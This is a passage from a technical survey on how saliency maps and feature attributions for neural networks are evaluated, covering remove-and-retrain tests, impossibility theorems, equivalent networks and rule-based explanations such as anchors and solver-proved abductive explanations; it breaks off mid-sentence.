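Hooker and colleagues proposed a procedure they call remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They compute a saliency map for every training and test picture and replace the highest-ranked 10 to 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour. They then train new networks from random weights on the altered training set and measure their accuracy on the altered test set. A better ranking should lower the accuracy more.

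Hooker and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (a collection of bird photographs) and a collection of food photographs. They trained five networks for each condition and used a random ranking and an edge detector as controls. They also ran the opposite test, keeping the highest-ranked pixels and removing the rest. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, of networks given only a tenth of the pixels.

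| Ranking | Only the top tenth kept | Only the bottom tenth kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Edge detector | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Plain gradient | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.4 | 68.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 63.3 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 53.4 | 10.4 |

The right-hand column shows the remove-and-retrain results for 90 per cent removal. Removing the pixels that plain gradients, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest reduced the retrained network's accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad was no better than random either, although it needs 15 maps for each picture. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

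The poor results are probably due in part to the signs of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked the scores from most positive to most negative, so the bottom tenth contains the most negative scores, which may matter to the network just as much as the most positive ones. When they squared the scores to rank them by size alone, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. The finding that these methods are no better than random therefore applies to the signed rankings.

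SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, which would explain why so little useful information was left. But the tenth of pixels they ranked highest was no more useful than a random tenth, and VarGrad's was much less useful. The test that removes pixels and the test that keeps them therefore ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders, as they did the breast and tail of the imaginary robin.

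### The retrained network is a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that remove-and-retrain measures the accuracy of a retrained network, not the one the map explains. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely also informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels contained the same information. They test several levels of removal because a sudden drop in accuracy when many pixels are removed can reveal this redundancy.

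A small example shows how redundancy can mislead. Let z and η be independent random numbers, and let a network see three features:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η, x₃ = η.

Suppose a network has inputs x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η and x₃ = η, where z and η are independent standard normal variables, and its task is to tell whether z is positive. The network computes x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, which equals z. If we set x₂ to its average value of 0, the output becomes z + ½η, which has the wrong sign about 15 per cent of the time, so the network relies on x₂. But a network retrained without x₂ can compute x₁ − x₃ and make no mistakes. Remove-and-retrain therefore shows that the task doesn't require x₂, even though the original network relies on it.

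Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features. All 16 shared a source of noise, but only 4 contained information about the label. As they removed the other 12, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly if the model was not retrained, but did not fall if it was. They took this as evidence that retraining is necessary. But the original model could use those 12 features to cancel the shared noise, so at least part of the drop without retraining reflects the model's real reliance on them.

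The retrained network may also learn from the shape of the removed region. If a map outlines every robin accurately, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a robin-shaped gap, and the network can learn to identify the bird from that shape. A variant of the test called ROAD is designed to reduce this leakage.

A more basic problem is that a map can do well without containing any information about the network, as *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proved. In the paper's example, each picture has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label depends only on the first. The maps rank the first pixel higher for one network and the second higher for another, and both networks are equally common. Removing the top-ranked pixel then leaves enough information for 75 per cent accuracy. Replacing every map with a fixed one that always ranks the first pixel higher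 lowers accuracy to 50 per cent, which is chance. This larger drop counts as the better result, even though the fixed map is the same for both networks.

Some shapes of map also score better on real photographs. Song and colleagues removed half the area of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. Neither method used a trained network to choose what to remove, but retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy with the scattered pixels removed and 28 per cent with the rectangle removed. Blurring the maps from existing methods also improved their remove-and-retrain results in 76 of 81 comparisons and their ROAD results in 78 of 81.

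*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found a similar effect on a dataset of small photographs. Grad-CAM's smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method, which matched Grad-CAM once the researchers smoothed its maps. For integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, accuracy dropped only after the researchers had removed 70 per cent of the pixels.

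Song and colleagues point out that blurring a map cannot add information about the network. But a blurred map could still rank regions better, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes noise. The random rectangle is therefore clearer evidence against the test than the blurring. A good result may come from the shape of the highlighted region, so without a control of similar shape, it is weak evidence that the network relies on the highlighted features.

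On Birdsnap, the squared or variance-based versions of Guided Backpropagation gave the best results. Removing the 90 per cent of pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy to 5.2 per cent, compared with 38.1 per cent for random removal. Yet the unmodified Guided Backpropagation maps change little with the class being explained. If a map highlights the whole bird, removing those pixels removes the evidence for every species, so the drop in accuracy does not show that the highlighted parts favour one species over another.

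### Do large gradients mark useful pixels?

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the top and the bottom of a ranking directly. Their measure, DiffROAR, is

accuracy with only the top k per cent kept − accuracy with only the bottom k per cent kept,

where both accuracies come from retrained networks. A random ranking scores 0 on average, and a negative score means that the lower-ranked pixels are more useful for the task. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient, ignoring its sign.

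The scores were positive for a small fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers, but mostly no better than random for a similar network trained on pictures of clothing. Two ResNets, one trained on small photographs and the other on a ten-category version of ImageNet, had negative scores whenever k was below 40 per cent. Networks trained to resist adversarial images did much better, with positive scores for most settings.

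DiffROAR also depends on retraining and on the shapes of the two sets of pixels, so Shah and colleagues built a task in which they knew which pixels were useful. Each BlockMNIST picture has two halves in random order. One half contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same in every picture. The trained networks were 99.99 per cent accurate, and their predictions almost never changed when the researchers blanked the pattern. Even so, the gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both the digit and the pattern, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

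Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradients were marking every place where a digit can appear, which they call feature leakage. When they always put the digit in the top half, the maps of ordinary networks highlighted only the digit. They also proved a version of the effect for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Each of their simplified inputs has d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks contains the signal, and all the others contain only noise. They showed that a network can separate the classes by the widest possible margin and have a gradient that is equally large on all of the first d/2 blocks and zero on the rest. With ten blocks, its gradient map therefore highlights five, although only one contains the signal.

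Such a map correctly shows sensitivity, since a small change at any of the five positions would change the output. It misleads only if someone takes it to show which position the network's decision is based on in this picture. Without noise, gradient times input would pick out the right position, because the other four contain zeros. The square pattern in BlockMNIST is not zero, so multiplying by the input might not help there.

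### Better ways to remove a feature

Instead of training a new network, researchers can look for a way to remove features that disturbs the existing network less. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four ways, using a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. It classified 57 per cent of the 116 test scans correctly. The network is a vision transformer, which divides each slice of a scan into patches.

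Poolpol and colleagues deleted patches in steps of 5 per cent, either by replacing them with an extreme black value, an extreme white value or the lowest intensity in the scan, or by excluding them from the transformer's attention calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better), averaged over the three categories, for a random order and three of the seven methods.

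| Method | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Excluded from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Gradient Attention Rollout extends attention rollout with gradients of the class score. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies gradients and activations at each position instead of averaging the gradients first.

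When patches are replaced with black, deleting them in a random order lowers the confidence almost as fast as following any of the maps, so the test barely separates the methods. HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. When the patches are excluded from attention instead, all three methods are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of methods changes with the kind of removal. The best two, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM, swap places, but they never differ by more than 0.01, and their confidence intervals overlap.

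The comparison also depends on whether a map is specific to one class. Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over the three categories raised its deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the result for a random order. Attention Rollout, which does not use the class, had an area of 0.413. Grad-CAM therefore beat Attention Rollout only when its maps were class-specific, so a direct comparison of the two would partly measure the benefit of using class information.

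Excluding a patch from attention avoids strange pixel values, but a scan with most of its patches missing may still be unfamiliar to the network. Training on masked inputs can address this. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tuned text models on inputs with some words masked, then tested statistically whether texts without the supposedly most important words were still in-distribution. Only for the models fine-tuned with masking were these texts consistently in-distribution. This approach explains and tests the same model, which answers the main objection to remove-and-retrain. However, the results apply only to that model, not to one already trained without masking.

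### Agreement and validity

The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires this kind of training, a condition that the paper calls *validity*. The other condition, *agreement*, is that the scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone makes it:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ,

where Δℓ is the observed change in the output score, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution scores predict, and ξ is the tolerance. If the scores predict that masking "wonderful" will lower the output by 2.0 and it actually falls by 1.7, the explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.5 but not with one of 0.1.

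Under this definition, a test can fail in two ways. A gradient may fail agreement because it describes the effect of a tiny change, while the user wants to know what happens if the word is removed. Replacing the word with zeros may fail validity because the network never learned to treat zeros as a missing word. A steep deletion curve alone does not show that either condition is met.

The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to fill in masked words, so it has learned to treat a mask as a missing word. Its input attributions use integrated gradients with the mask's embedding as the baseline. Because masking replaces a word completely, the model was trained on the two ends of the path from the mask to the word, but not on the blends of the two embeddings in between. This contradicts the paper's argument that the whole path passes through states the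 model encountered in training.

Even with a familiar baseline, the scores may not match the effects of masking single words. Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the effect of masking all the words together. In the min(x₁, x₂) example, a feature scored 0 although removing it alone changed the output. Checking whether the scores predict the effects of masking single words therefore requires masking the words one at a time and comparing.

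### Turning a bright region into a prediction

People usually describe a saliency map in terms of objects and intentions rather than pixels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied this habit in research on agents that learn to play Atari games. They reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, with 46 such claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

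Some of the claims could not be tested at all. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it's unclear what observation would show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues recommend putting such claims into a standard form:

*these objects are salient* ⇒ *the agent has learned this representation*, resulting in *this behaviour*.

The main example comes from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Skilled agents often open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps can be bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them. If so, the bright region should move with the tunnel.

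Atrey and colleagues tested this using a version of the game that let them change its internal state and then drew a normal screen. Hiding or blurring pixels can't test it, because that produces screens the game would never display. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways and, in another test, reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together. The bright region did not reliably follow the tunnel in either case. So the brightness on the original screen was not due simply to the presence of a tunnel, or to its position relative to the ball and paddle.

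This result is evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. The agent may still have learned to use tunnels in the places where it normally makes them, since a tunnel elsewhere may be unfamiliar even on a normal screen. The experiment also compares saliency maps only with each other, so it doesn't test the agent's behaviour. Moving the tunnel and recording where the agent sends the ball would help show whether the agent relies on the tunnel. Consistent results for many tunnels would make it more plausible that the agent represents tunnels, but establishing this would still require evidence from inside the network.

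### Cues that the user does not suspect

Saliency maps have helped to find faults in networks, such as a classifier that used fingers to recognise a fish. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports that several methods exposed networks that relied on the backgrounds of photographs, but were less successful at identifying mislabelled training pictures. In the paper's user study, participants failed to identify defective networks from the maps and relied mainly on the networks' predictions.

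In real use, nobody tells the user which fault to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation by planting misleading cues in training pictures and confirming that the networks relied on them. The explanation methods they tested, including saliency maps, did not reliably reveal a cue that the user didn't already know about, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue it did not use.

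These results support using a map to form suspicions or to look into a suspicion the user already has. If the map of a cancer scan is bright over a surgical staple, the user has reason to test the network on edited scans, but a map that is dark there isn't good evidence that the network ignores staples. A cue like blur is even harder to find this way, because it has no outline and the map may look like one that highlights the scenery.

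*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) cites two studies of whether saliency maps help people predict what a network will do. In one, the network answered questions about pictures, and seeing the maps did not improve people's predictions. In the other, the maps improved predictions about new images only slightly. Such studies measure the maps' usefulness to people, not their faithfulness to the network, but they give little reason to think that a user can infer what a network relies on from a few maps.

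### Stating the claim so that it can fail

Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers have trusted their intuitions about such pictures too readily, and recommend using those intuitions as a source of hypotheses. They show how to improve a hypothesis about neurons that respond to particular features. "Such neurons are the foundation of the network's function" is too vague to test. "Such neurons exist" can be tested, but finding them would not show that they matter. "Silencing them should lower accuracy" is better because it predicts the result of an intervention.

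In the strongest version of this test, researchers also predict where the effect should appear and name a rival explanation. If single neurons matter, silencing those that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and silencing the more selective ones should lower it more. If the network instead spreads its detection of curves across many neurons, removing that shared pattern of activity should lower accuracy more than silencing single neurons.

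The robin map can lead to hypotheses of the same kind. One is that recolouring the breast grey lowers the robin score by at least 2 in most photographs, while recolouring an equal area of lawn does not. This is a claim of reliance, and an experiment on the input can refute it. "The network looks at the breast" is too vague to test. No experiment on the input can settle whether the network has a red-breast detector, because that is a claim about content.

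Researchers who look inside the network still need to intervene on it to check whether the features they find matter. Leavitt and Morcos describe a language model with a neuron whose activity closely tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers silenced that neuron, the model could still detect sentiment almost as well as before.

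## What one score per feature leaves undetermined

A saliency map gives each feature only one number, so it does not show how several features work together. This is true even when the map is correct, the method passes the randomization checks, and hiding the highlighted pixels lowers the robin score.

### Three functions with the same scores

Let x₁ be 1 if a photograph shows a red breast and 0 if it doesn't, and define x₂ the same way for a thin beak. A network could combine them into a robin score in at least three ways. The product x₁x₂ is 1 only if both features are present, like a logical AND. The expression x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ is 1 if at least one is present, like an OR. The average (x₁ + x₂)/2 is 0.5 if only one is present and 1 if both are.

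Suppose the photograph shows both features, so the input is (1, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). All three functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. On the straight line between these points, both features equal α, so the gradient for x₁ is α for AND, 1 − α for OR and ½ for the average. Each gradient has a mean of ½ as α goes from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients gives the same scores for all three functions.

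| Function | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient at (1, 1) | Output after removing x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | (½, ½) | (1, 1) | 0 |
| OR | (½, ½) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Average | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | ½ |

If the map attributes half of the robin score to the breast, removing the breast halves the score only on average. Any other formula that satisfies completeness and treats interchangeable features alike would give the same result, because the two features' scores must be equal and add up to 1.

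Plain gradients do separate the three functions at this point, but only because of how these functions happen to behave right next to (1, 1). Consider

(2x₁ − x₁²)(2x₂ − x₂²),

an AND that levels off as each feature approaches 1. Its gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0), the same as for OR, and integrated gradients again gives (½, ½). Yet removing x₁ takes the output to 0, whereas with OR it stays at 1. Even someone who has both maps can't tell these two functions apart.

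The missing information is the interaction between the features, which we can measure as

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

The interaction between the two features is 1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. A method could report this number for every pair of features, but a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has more than a billion pairs of pixels, and pairs don't capture conditions that involve three or more features. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work on integrated gradients does not address interactions between features or the logic the network uses.

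The problem is worse for an exclusive OR (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the two features is present. Its formula is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so its output at (1, 1) is 0, the same as at the baseline. Integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0 there, as it would for a network that ignores them, even though removing either one would raise the output to 1.

### Networks trained on logical rules

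A similar problem arises with trained networks. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) trained small convolutional networks and transformers on 21 artificial datasets whose labels follow from AND, OR and XOR gates, with some inputs that have no effect on the label. Since the researchers knew the rules, they could list the smallest sets of inputs that determine each label. For example, all of an AND gate's inputs are needed to show that it is true, but one negative input is enough to show that it is false.

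A method failed on an example if it ranked any necessary input below an irrelevant one. Among networks that classified every test example correctly, integrated gradients had the lowest failure rate of the 14 methods, at about 25 per cent of examples, while Grad-CAM failed on about 49 per cent. All the methods had difficulty with XOR. How negative scores were interpreted is unlikely to explain these failures, because Schwenke and Atzmueller tried three interpretations and used the one that worked best for each method.

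They also masked every input that scored no higher than the highest-scoring irrelevant input, then trained new networks on what was left. The new networks were often more accurate than was logically possible from the remaining inputs alone. The pattern of masked inputs must therefore have revealed part of the answer, much as a robin-shaped gap in a photograph reveals the bird.

Some of the failures may be correct descriptions of the network. As Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge, an irrelevant input can slightly shift a network's numerical output even when the network gets every label right. A map that highlights this input accurately shows the network's sensitivity and is wrong only about the rule. Either way, a reader could not work out the rule from the map, even though the network always followed it when choosing a label.

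Scores for pairs of inputs contained more of the missing information. The researchers built a simple classifier that adds up average scores, and measured how often it agreed with the original network. Agreement was higher with pairs than with single inputs for all 14 methods, though for integrated gradients it rose only from 50 to 63 per cent.

Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that XOR is rare in photographs and text. An object usually consists of several parts (AND), each of which can take many forms (OR), and one object seldom rules out another. The rarity of XOR might explain why maps often find the right object in a photograph. But the robin example needs only AND and OR, so it would still be ambiguous.

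### When the scores are no better than a guess

The robin example concerns removing a feature completely. Smaller changes raise a different problem, which *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) analyses as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by at most δ from its current value. One hypothesis might be that raising the feature raises the output, and the other that it lowers it. The user sees only the attribution scores and may choose between the hypotheses by any rule, including a partly random one.

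The rule's specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Flipping a coin gives ½ for each, and always choosing the first hypothesis gives 1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any rule that uses only the scores from a complete and linear method,

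specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

so the user can't be sure of doing better than by guessing.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The method satisfies completeness.
- It satisfies a weak form of linearity. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score that its own function would give it.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. A black image usually does.
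- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Integrated gradients meets the conditions on the method. So does SHAP, which applies the averaging method from economics to the features of a model.

The idea of the proof is to leave the function alone near the input and bend it further away until the score comes out as desired. Take a single feature with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and suppose the user asks about values between 0.8 and 1.2. Here are three possible models:

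- *rising*: f(x) = x;
- *flat*: f(x) = 1.25x up to 0.8, and 1 from there on;
- *falling*: f(x) = 1.5x up to 0.8, and 2 − x from there on.

All three models are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives each a score of 1. The score therefore can't show whether a small increase in the feature would raise the output, lower it or do nothing. Changing the models' value at the baseline could produce any other score without affecting their behaviour near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to several features by adding up functions of this kind, and linearity keeps each feature's score separate.

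The plain gradient is 1, 0 and −1 for these models, which is the correct answer to the question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always succeed at detecting local sensitivity if the range of changes is small enough. The score of 1 also correctly measures the effect of returning the feature to its baseline. Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they were not designed for, and this is a good example.

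A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average. Let each model be f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let the input be 1. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for about 29 to 31 per cent of the models.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets, five of tabular data and three of images, and moved one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher output and, in a separate task, whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input, did much better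 on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The researchers treated each pixel as a feature, so the image results apply to single pixels. People usually read a map by its regions, and the results are weaker evidence about those, such as whether a robin's highlighted breast affects the network's robin score.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose a pixel can change by up to 0.1, the output's slope is never steeper than 1, and we want to detect any effect of at least 0.01. With that slope, an effect of 0.01 needs a pixel change of at least 0.01 to build up, so the output must differ from its original value over at least a tenth of the range. Fifty random trials would all miss that part of the range with probability at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about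 0.5 per cent.

The number of model runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten pixels of a watermark with about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of real effects with no false alarms. A gradient map takes much less computation, so it remains useful for deciding which pixels to test.

### Useful advice and stable maps

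People sometimes want to use an explanation to decide what to change. Suppose a person can change their input by at most δ and needs to raise their score by τ. An attribution method is recourse-sensitive if its attributions point towards a change that achieves this whenever one exists. It is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input, so that people with almost identical inputs don't receive very different advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous functions no method can be both.

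The function x² shows why. Let δ be 1 and τ be ½. A person below −¼ can gain ½ only by moving left, and a person above ¼ only by moving right. Between those points, either direction works. The attribution must therefore be negative below −¼ and positive above ¼, so if it is continuous, it must be 0 somewhere between them. A score of 0 gives no direction, even though the person there could succeed by moving either way. SmoothGrad gives this function a score of 2x, which is 0 at x = 0.

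Fokkema and colleagues found the same problem with a program that accepts a profile picture only if the person contrasts enough with the background. For one rejected picture, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave every pixel a score of 0, even though darkening the background could have got the picture accepted.

An attribution can have both properties for some simple models, such as linear classifiers when the person only wants to reach the preferred class. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest giving people a set of possible directions instead of a single attribution. The OR function poses a similar difficulty, since one list of scores can't express "change either this or that".

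### Are trained networks better behaved?

One objection to these theorems is that they rely on functions chosen to cause trouble, whereas training may produce simpler ones. This is partly right, since the theorems don't show that the scores mislead for any particular network, and all the usual methods describe a linear model correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that gradients did well on some tabular datasets because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. But the failures on images and logical rules occurred in ordinary trained networks.

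In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out what the reply has to assume. They start with all the functions the model might compute, given what we already know about it. Learning the model's output for one input rules out some of these functions, and an explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well the set can fit random labels.

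Gradients are informative by this standard if we know that the function is linear, since its value and gradient at one point determine it completely. They are not informative if all we know is that the function is differentiable. For example,

f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(10,000x)

is never more than 0.001 away from a straight line with slope 1, but its own slope varies between −9 and 11. The gradient at one point is still correct about tiny changes there, but says almost nothing about the overall trend. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients become informative again if the function's slopes and curvature are known to be small enough.

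Anyone who defends a map with this reply therefore needs evidence that their own network is smooth or simple enough around the photograph. Günther and colleagues propose that developers disclose such properties, or guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

### Different networks that compute the same function

Scores for pairs of features or enough test runs could tell AND from OR. But even complete knowledge of the function would not settle the claims about content and structure, because different networks can compute the same function. Here are two small ones, again with a red breast as x₁ and a thin beak as x₂:

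- *Network A*: x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- *Network B*: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

For every input, both networks return the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 1, so both act as an OR when the features are 0 or 1. Each has one hidden unit, a ReLU. For these binary inputs, the unit in network A is active only if the red breast and thin beak are both present, while the unit in network B is active only if both are absent. So only network A has a component for "red breast and thin beak together".

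At (1, 1), integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (½, ½) for both networks, and the plain gradient is (0, 0) for both. Implementation invariance guarantees that the maps agree for every input and baseline. Any rule that infers the hidden unit's role from these maps must therefore give the same answer for A and B, and that answer will be wrong for one of them. Silencing the hidden unit distinguishes the networks, because at (1, 1) the output of A rises from 1 to 2 while that of B stays at 1. Mapping more inputs or hiding pixels can't distinguish them, because the results depend only on the function that both networks compute.

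*Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), which introduced integrated gradients, says that attributions should ideally depend on what a network computes and not on how it is built, even though equivalent networks can have very different internal structures. Training might arrive at either of two equivalent sets of weights by chance, and the paper considers it undesirable for the scores to depend on which. But scores that don't depend on how a network is built can't be evidence for one internal structure over another.

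The problem also occurs in larger networks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared a recurrent network, in which units feed back into one another, with a chain that passes signals in only one direction. The two had exactly the same input-output statistics when the experimenters read the output, so no number of such trials could distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

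He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a binary sequence contained an odd number of 1s. All were 100 per cent accurate, but the smallest group of hidden units that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Evidence from inside a network may not identify a single mechanism either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found that several circuits with little overlap can each account faithfully for the same ability of a language model.

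Maps from equally accurate networks often differ. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify heart traces, maps from networks trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study suggests that the networks had learned different internal representations, but the maps could also differ because networks with similar accuracy can compute different functions. Maps of different functions should differ even if the method is implementation-invariant. If two features carry almost the same information, for example, one network may rely mainly on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in such cases no complete ranking of the features can be both faithful to each network and stable from one network to the next.

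Guided Backpropagation violates implementation invariance. At (1, 1), it gives (1, 1) for network A and (0, 0) for network B. In A, each feature connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, and the method discards the negative signal that reaches the hidden unit. In B, the hidden unit is inactive, so the method passes no signal back to the features.

Even so, the map for A is not evidence of a component that detects the breast and beak together, because a network that computes x₁ + x₂ with no hidden units also gets (1, 1). Similarly, a network that ignores both features gets (0, 0), just like B. In A, Guided Backpropagation discarded the only signal that passed through the component that detects both features. A method that breaks implementation invariance responds to some details of how a network is built, but those details may not correspond to what its components represent.

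## Explaining the decision by a rule

A rule gives conditions on the input and the decision that follows from them, so it can distinguish features that are needed together from features that can replace each other. For example, the rule "if the picture shows a red breast or a thin beak, the network answers 'robin'" contains an "or", which a saliency map cannot show. How far we can trust a rule depends on how we obtained it. We can fit a rule to a sample of the network's answers, estimate how often it holds near one input, or have a solver prove it.

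### Rules fitted to the network's answers

Rule extraction starts with a few thousand inputs and the network's answer to each, right or wrong. We then train a simple model to predict those answers. This is usually a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, or a rule list, a series of if-then statements checked in order until one applies. In a tree for the bird classifier, the first question might be whether the breast is red and, if it is, the next might be whether the beak is thin. Fidelity is the share of new inputs on which the simple model and the network agree.

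If the network labels 5 per cent of the test photographs "robin", a tree that never uses that label can still have a fidelity of 95 per cent, so it's better to measure agreement on each class separately. A tree can also agree with the network while using different features. If robins in the sample usually stand on lawns, the tree may test for grass while the network relies on the bird's breast, and only edited photographs would reveal the difference.

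Proving something about the tree doesn't show that it is true of the network. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) notes that some earlier methods computed explanations with a proved guarantee on a simpler stand-in model, and that the guarantee does not necessarily hold for the original network.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced anchors in 2018. An anchor is a rule that explains one prediction and also applies to similar inputs. The search for an anchor starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time from the input, and tests each candidate on randomly altered inputs. A rule's precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying it for which the model gives the same answer as for the original. Its coverage is the share of all altered inputs that satisfy it. The goal is to find the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is above a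 chosen level, such as 95 per cent.

For the film review "The plot drags but the acting is wonderful", one possible rule is "if the review contains 'wonderful', it is positive". If the network rates 970 of 1,000 altered reviews containing that word as positive, the rule's precision is about 97 per cent. If 4 per cent of all altered reviews contain the word, its coverage is 4 per cent. Requiring "acting" as well might raise the precision to 99 per cent but lower the coverage to 1 per cent.

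A rule's precision is only an estimate, based on samples. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a standard bound for a similar estimate. Under that bound, 738 samples are enough to get within 5 percentage points of the true value with 95 per cent confidence. This holds for a rule chosen in advance. A search that picks the best of many candidates needs more samples, because the chosen rule may have scored well by chance.

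The result also depends on how the method alters the inputs. Random word swaps may seldom produce "far from wonderful", a phrase people do write. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) counts anchors among the heuristic methods, which are not robust to adversarial changes, and contrasts these methods with explanations that logically imply the decision.

### Rules that a solver proves

An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the network's decision whatever the other features are. If the input is v and the network assigns it class c, a set S of features guarantees the decision when

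for every allowed input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then the class of x is c.

The set is minimal if removing any one feature from it breaks the guarantee. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a network that approves credit for every applicant who has a job and a good loan history, whatever their income and age.

In 2019 Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva proposed a way to find such sets for neural networks:

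1. Fix every feature at its value in the input.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
3. Have a solver look for a counterexample, meaning an input that matches all the fixed values but gets a different class.
4. If no counterexample exists, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining feature.

The features still fixed at the end form the explanation. One pass is enough because freeing more features cannot remove a counterexample, so a feature that was necessary when tested remains necessary later.

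The solver works on the network's actual weights. For a ReLU with input a and output y, where a lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, it uses the constraints

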